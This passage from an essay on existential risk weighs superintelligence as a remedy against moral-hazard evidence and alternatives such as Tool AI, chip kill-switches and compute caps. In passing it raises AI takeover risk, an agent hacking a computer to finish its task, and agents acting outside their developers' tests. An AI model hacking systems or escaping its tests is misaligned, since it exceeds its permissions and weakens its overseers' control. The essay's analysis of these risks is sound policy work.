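He is much less confident where people are the obstacle. He expects AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, but is less sure that it can make poor countries rich, partly because corruption and weak institutions would remain. On peace, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to help, because both sides in a conflict can use it. He proposes a political solution, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, uses it to become militarily superior, and shares the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He thinks this would take extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and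 when to reward.

One problem with leaving present risks to a future AI is that greater intelligence seems to help most against natural disease, which is one of the dangers least likely to end humanity. It seems to help least against nuclear war and deliberately made weapons, where defenders face an intelligent opponent.

AI's results in mathematics fit the same pattern. Mathematics doesn't require cell cultures, clinical trials or parliaments, and a computer can check a formal proof. AI can therefore help a great deal when a problem needs only new ideas, but many political problems, such as the fate of New START, have other obstacles.

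A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that a much smarter AI would find no way to speed up or get around most of these obstacles. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks that AI might replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, or help improve the system of clinical trials, so that limits that are firm at first loosen later. This is a good reason not to declare a problem unsolvable by superintelligence, but it doesn't justify stopping work on the problem, because nobody can say when an unknown method will be ready.

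### Whether hope weakens present effort

Some people worry that the promise of a future remedy makes people try less hard now. Economists call this moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so is less careful about locking up at night.

Protection only sometimes makes people take more risks. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*, a review of the evidence from other fields, cites an estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2 percent for each percentage point increase in the share of drivers with insurance. But researchers have found no sign that seat belt laws make people drive more dangerously. One difference is that insurance covers some costs of careless driving, such as repairs and lawsuits, that a seat belt does not.

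The closest evidence on how hope for future technology affects present action comes from research on carbon removal and on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Both could tempt people to put off cutting emissions.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to read about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Everyone also read short texts on abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. They could also click on links to climate petitions and say whether they supported a carbon tax.

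Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference to participants' opinions or behaviour, and further tests suggested that any real effect was too small to matter much. The experiment is better evidence than an ordinary survey because it measured behaviour as well as opinions. But the sums involved were well under a pound, and participants made their choices minutes after reading a single neutral text, so the experiment could not show what years of optimistic news would do.

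Earlier experiments had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe one in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, another in which it increased support for a carbon tax, and a third in which it made Germans more willing to pay for climate protection. A British study found no effect. Results for carbon removal are just as mixed, and one study that allowed for the effect of being reminded of climate change found no moral hazard.

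*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect mitigation* reports a much larger experiment, on about 340,000 Facebook users. Compared with ordinary climate messages, messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal had little effect on users' willingness to support an American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers or framings. Those exceptions may matter here, because people who promote superintelligence seldom describe it in balanced terms. Sam Altman, for example, listed fixing the climate alongside founding a space colony.

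The public may also be the wrong group to study. In October 2025, the researcher Olaf Corry objected to a similar study's conclusions in a message that MacCracken (2025) answered on a mailing list. He accepted that a short text has little effect on opinions but doubted that public opinion decides whether governments and companies cut emissions. Ministers, investors and energy firms might respond differently to a possible alternative to cutting emissions.

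*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models how geoengineering could affect other efforts to limit warming. A put is a financial contract that protects an investor if prices fall, and geoengineering gives the whole economy similar protection against warming. In the model, this protection lowers the optimal carbon tax, so emissions rise, fossil fuels become more valuable and the switch to clean energy slows down. The risk that geoengineering will suddenly stop gives companies a reason to research carbon removal, which is the only permanent solution. But in the main version of the model, geoengineering delays this research until CO2 reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today.

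The lower tax in the model makes sense, because if the later remedy works, a sensible government does somewhat less now. Harm comes from relying on a remedy more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a city would need a $100 million flood barrier unless a new technology made it unnecessary. If the technology has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, the city may reasonably build something cheaper. But if the mayor believes the chance is 90 percent and it is actually 30, the city will probably have only the cheaper barrier when the flood comes.

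Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that countries should cut emissions as fast as possible and save carbon removal for past emissions and those hardest to avoid. This is a moral argument and does not measure how much effort anyone has abandoned. The studies give little reason to think that hope for AI makes ordinary citizens complacent. They do not show how it affects the few people, such as Schmidt, who decide where to spend billions of dollars.

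### When the remedy is one of the dangers

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rated AI as the most likely cause of human extinction or something comparable. People who want to make humanity safe by building superintelligence therefore have to solve one of the largest existential risks before the AI can reduce the others. The danger of nuclear weapons is no reason to think that the AI will be safe.

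Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives reason to doubt that people could get all the benefits of powerful AI from a weaker and safer one. He attributes both the benefits and the "civilizational concerns" to the same powerful AI, repeating his earlier definition of it word for word.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* adds an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To solve problems that humans have failed to solve, a system must be free to set goals, collect information and try strategies that nobody suggested. The same freedom lets it choose goals that are bad for people. The argument goes too far if it means that the system must choose its own ultimate purpose. A program searching for a proof sets thousands of smaller goals along the way, but its purpose is still to find the proof. Smaller goals can cause harm too, though, and an AI whose only goal is to finish its task may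 still break into a computer that holds something useful.

Defenders can answer that a dangerous remedy is sometimes worth taking. In the eighteenth century, before there was a vaccine, doctors protected people from smallpox by infecting them with it through a scratch in the skin. This killed around 2 percent of patients, while smallpox caught in the ordinary way killed perhaps 20 to 30 percent, so many people were right to accept the procedure. The plan is therefore not strictly circular, and it succeeds if the risk of the remedy is smaller than the risk it removes.

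The doctors, however, knew the two death rates from thousands of patients. No comparable data exist for launching superintelligence, and a failure might leave no one to learn from it. Patients also risked mainly their own lives, although they could infect their neighbours.

A more practical answer is to use weaker AI to make stronger AI safe. Forethought suggests that automating alignment research could turn a problem that human researchers could not solve in time into one that mainly requires enough computing power. People would have to be able to check the weaker system's work, and safety research would have to be automated no later than research on making AI more capable. If capability research were automated first, AI systems would improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. Even with a careful step-by-step approach, the risk would accumulate. Five generations of AI, each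 with a 2 percent risk of disaster, would carry a total risk of almost 10 percent.

### Macías's challenge

These objections do not remove the present dangers. In *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, Macías insists that people who want to ban AGI should at least propose their own way out of the nuclear age. Logically, they can oppose AGI without one, just as a doctor can show that an operation is more likely to kill a patient than the disease is without having a cure. But it is fair to ask for a proposal from anyone who expects a ban to last for centuries, because the other risks would keep adding up.

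Macías partly answers it himself. He suggests small nuclear power plants and decentralised manufacturing, so that people could live and work further apart and an enemy would have fewer targets worth destroying. He also suggests artificial food, which could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. He thinks AI could speed up the development of all of these even if it never became an AGI. He concedes that better institutions might eventually provide a lasting solution, as Jackson Wagner hoped.

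#### Narrow AI

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that people don't have to choose between building superintelligence now and never having its benefits. They want more work on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI that speeds up medical research, but would stay well away from anything that brought superintelligence even slightly closer. Their proposals mostly concern diseases that kill individuals, so they answer Bostrom's argument from ageing better than Macías's argument.

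Aguirre has a broader proposal, which he calls "Tool AI". He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to avoid building systems that have all three. They could still build a highly intelligent program that only predicts protein structures, or a system that can discuss any subject but works under close human supervision. He believes such tools could transform medicine and science, and that people could govern their risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies.

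To enforce the distinction, governments would cap the computing power used to train or run any single AI system. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited tools would get some legal protection. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but he admits that the political will is missing.

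Tool AI would leave several problems unsolved. A tool for designing medicines could help somebody design a poison, and no tool prevents a government from starting a war it wants. A collection of tools also might not detect a weapon that nobody had imagined. Aguirre's plan does allow that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it understands how to do so safely.

#### Whether narrow tools can stay narrow

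A protein predictor will probably stay narrow, because its makers train it on one kind of data to produce one kind of answer, and using it won't teach it to negotiate. But the tools that would help most with political dangers are general from the start, because an AI that forecasts wars or proposes treaties has to know about history, economics and human motives. Such a system remains a tool only because people limit what it can do by itself.

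That limit is easy to remove. A company can give a chatbot a goal, access to the internet and permission to work for several days, without training a new model. It has a strong reason to do so, because a system that stops to ask for approval is slower and needs more staff. Aguirre noted in 2025 that the big companies were already putting vast resources into autonomous agents. By the summer of 2026, some agents had acted outside the tests their developers had set up.

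Caps on computing power would make it harder to add more intelligence, but they would become less effective as training methods improved. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) discusses a Californian bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after five years a fixed cap would allow companies to train models that had once needed 243 times as much computing power as the cap permits. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, banning uses of computing power that had been legal the year before.

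Narrow tools can also speed up general AI indirectly. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests judging them one at a time. Software for negotiators has little to do with the main line of AI research, so it would probably have very little effect on when superintelligence arrives. Automating research in one field could make it easier to automate research in others, including AI, and Forethought would weigh that drawback against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

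#### Defence first

Buterin would rather make the world hard to attack than rely on whoever controls the most powerful AI. He was especially convinced by the criticism that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there will be no time to build the defences, and governments must also slow down the dangerous technology.

He first suggests making people pay for the harm their AI does. Users, developers, and companies that offer AI services could all be liable, as could the owner of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give every power station and laboratory a reason to improve its security. If something stronger is necessary, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

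One version would make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all signed off every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Each signature would apply to all the chips at once, so the bodies could not shut down one company and let its rival continue. Consumer laptops would be exempt. The system would do little harm while nobody used it, but all the major powers would have to buy chips that foreigners could help to switch off.

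Their armed forces are the least likely to agree. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. His approach also does little to protect against nuclear weapons, where attack is far easier than defence. And he does not expect humans to do without superintelligence for ever. In his preferred future, AI begins as a tool and people gradually connect to it more closely, eventually through brain implants, until the superintelligence is a combination of humans and machines.

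#### AI that reduces existential risk

Forethought takes a position between Aguirre's and the accelerationists'. It argues that AI will keep improving, so people should bring forward the uses that make humanity safer. Some would help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting the effects of a new technology or checking facts. Others would help people cooperate. For example, an AI arms inspector could examine a secret factory and report only whether it broke a treaty. Others would address particular dangers, such as by screening DNA orders or making powerful AI models harder to steal.

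Companies will build many of these anyway, so a deliberate effort might gain only a few months. Forethought thinks those months could still matter, because they may determine whether the protection or the danger comes first. The biosecurity experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2025 expected safeguards on AI models and DNA orders to cut the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. On those figures, having the safeguards six months earlier would remove about half a percentage point of risk.

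Anyone can start such a project without permission. Useful work includes collecting examples for training the AI, designing tests of how well it negotiates, and persuading officials to adopt it. Forethought suggests that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be doing this.

The tools for cooperation could be dangerous. A small group might use them to seize power and keep it. If AI let governments make binding promises, some might use it to make threats they could not withdraw. Countries could also permanently commit to a bad agreement. These tools also leave the final decision with people, so they help only if leaders want to know the truth and would prefer a fair deal to a victory.

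#### A long halt and human enhancement

Some opponents of superintelligence would combine a long halt with human enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic selection that make people more capable. Smarter humans might then solve alignment, or manage the other dangers well enough without superintelligence. This would be slow, since a child born from an embryo selected in 2030 would probably not be doing research before the mid-2050s. Over a thirty-year halt, the other dangers would add about 2.4 percentage points of existential risk on Ord's figures, and about 19 on Scott Alexander's much more pessimistic view of a future without AI.

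Implants and drugs might work sooner, but nobody knows how much they could improve judgement, and the risks of genetic selection are hard to foresee. Amodei notes that many genes contribute to mental illness, so parents who screened embryos for it might unknowingly select against good qualities too, although recent studies suggest this problem may be smaller than people thought. Enhanced people would still belong to rival countries. Nielsen's worry about dangerous knowledge also applies to them, because a brilliant chemist can discover a terrible weapon without AI.

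#### What counts as a way out

None of these proposals removes every danger, which Macías could say proves his point, but for an exit it is enough that the risk keeps falling. If the rate stayed at the experts' 0.24 percent a year, a nuclear catastrophe would be almost certain in the long run. If governments instead halved the rate every thirty years, starting now, the chance over the whole future would be about 10 percent. The experts thought that six fairly ordinary measures could achieve the first halving.

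Later halvings would be harder, and recent history supports Macías's warning that progress can reverse. His reply is weakest on the need for haste, because he himself writes that each day humanity survives by makeshift means is another day to find a permanent solution. Anything that lowers the yearly risk gives humanity more time to find one, and this applies even if, as some people think, the permanent solution will be a superintelligence.
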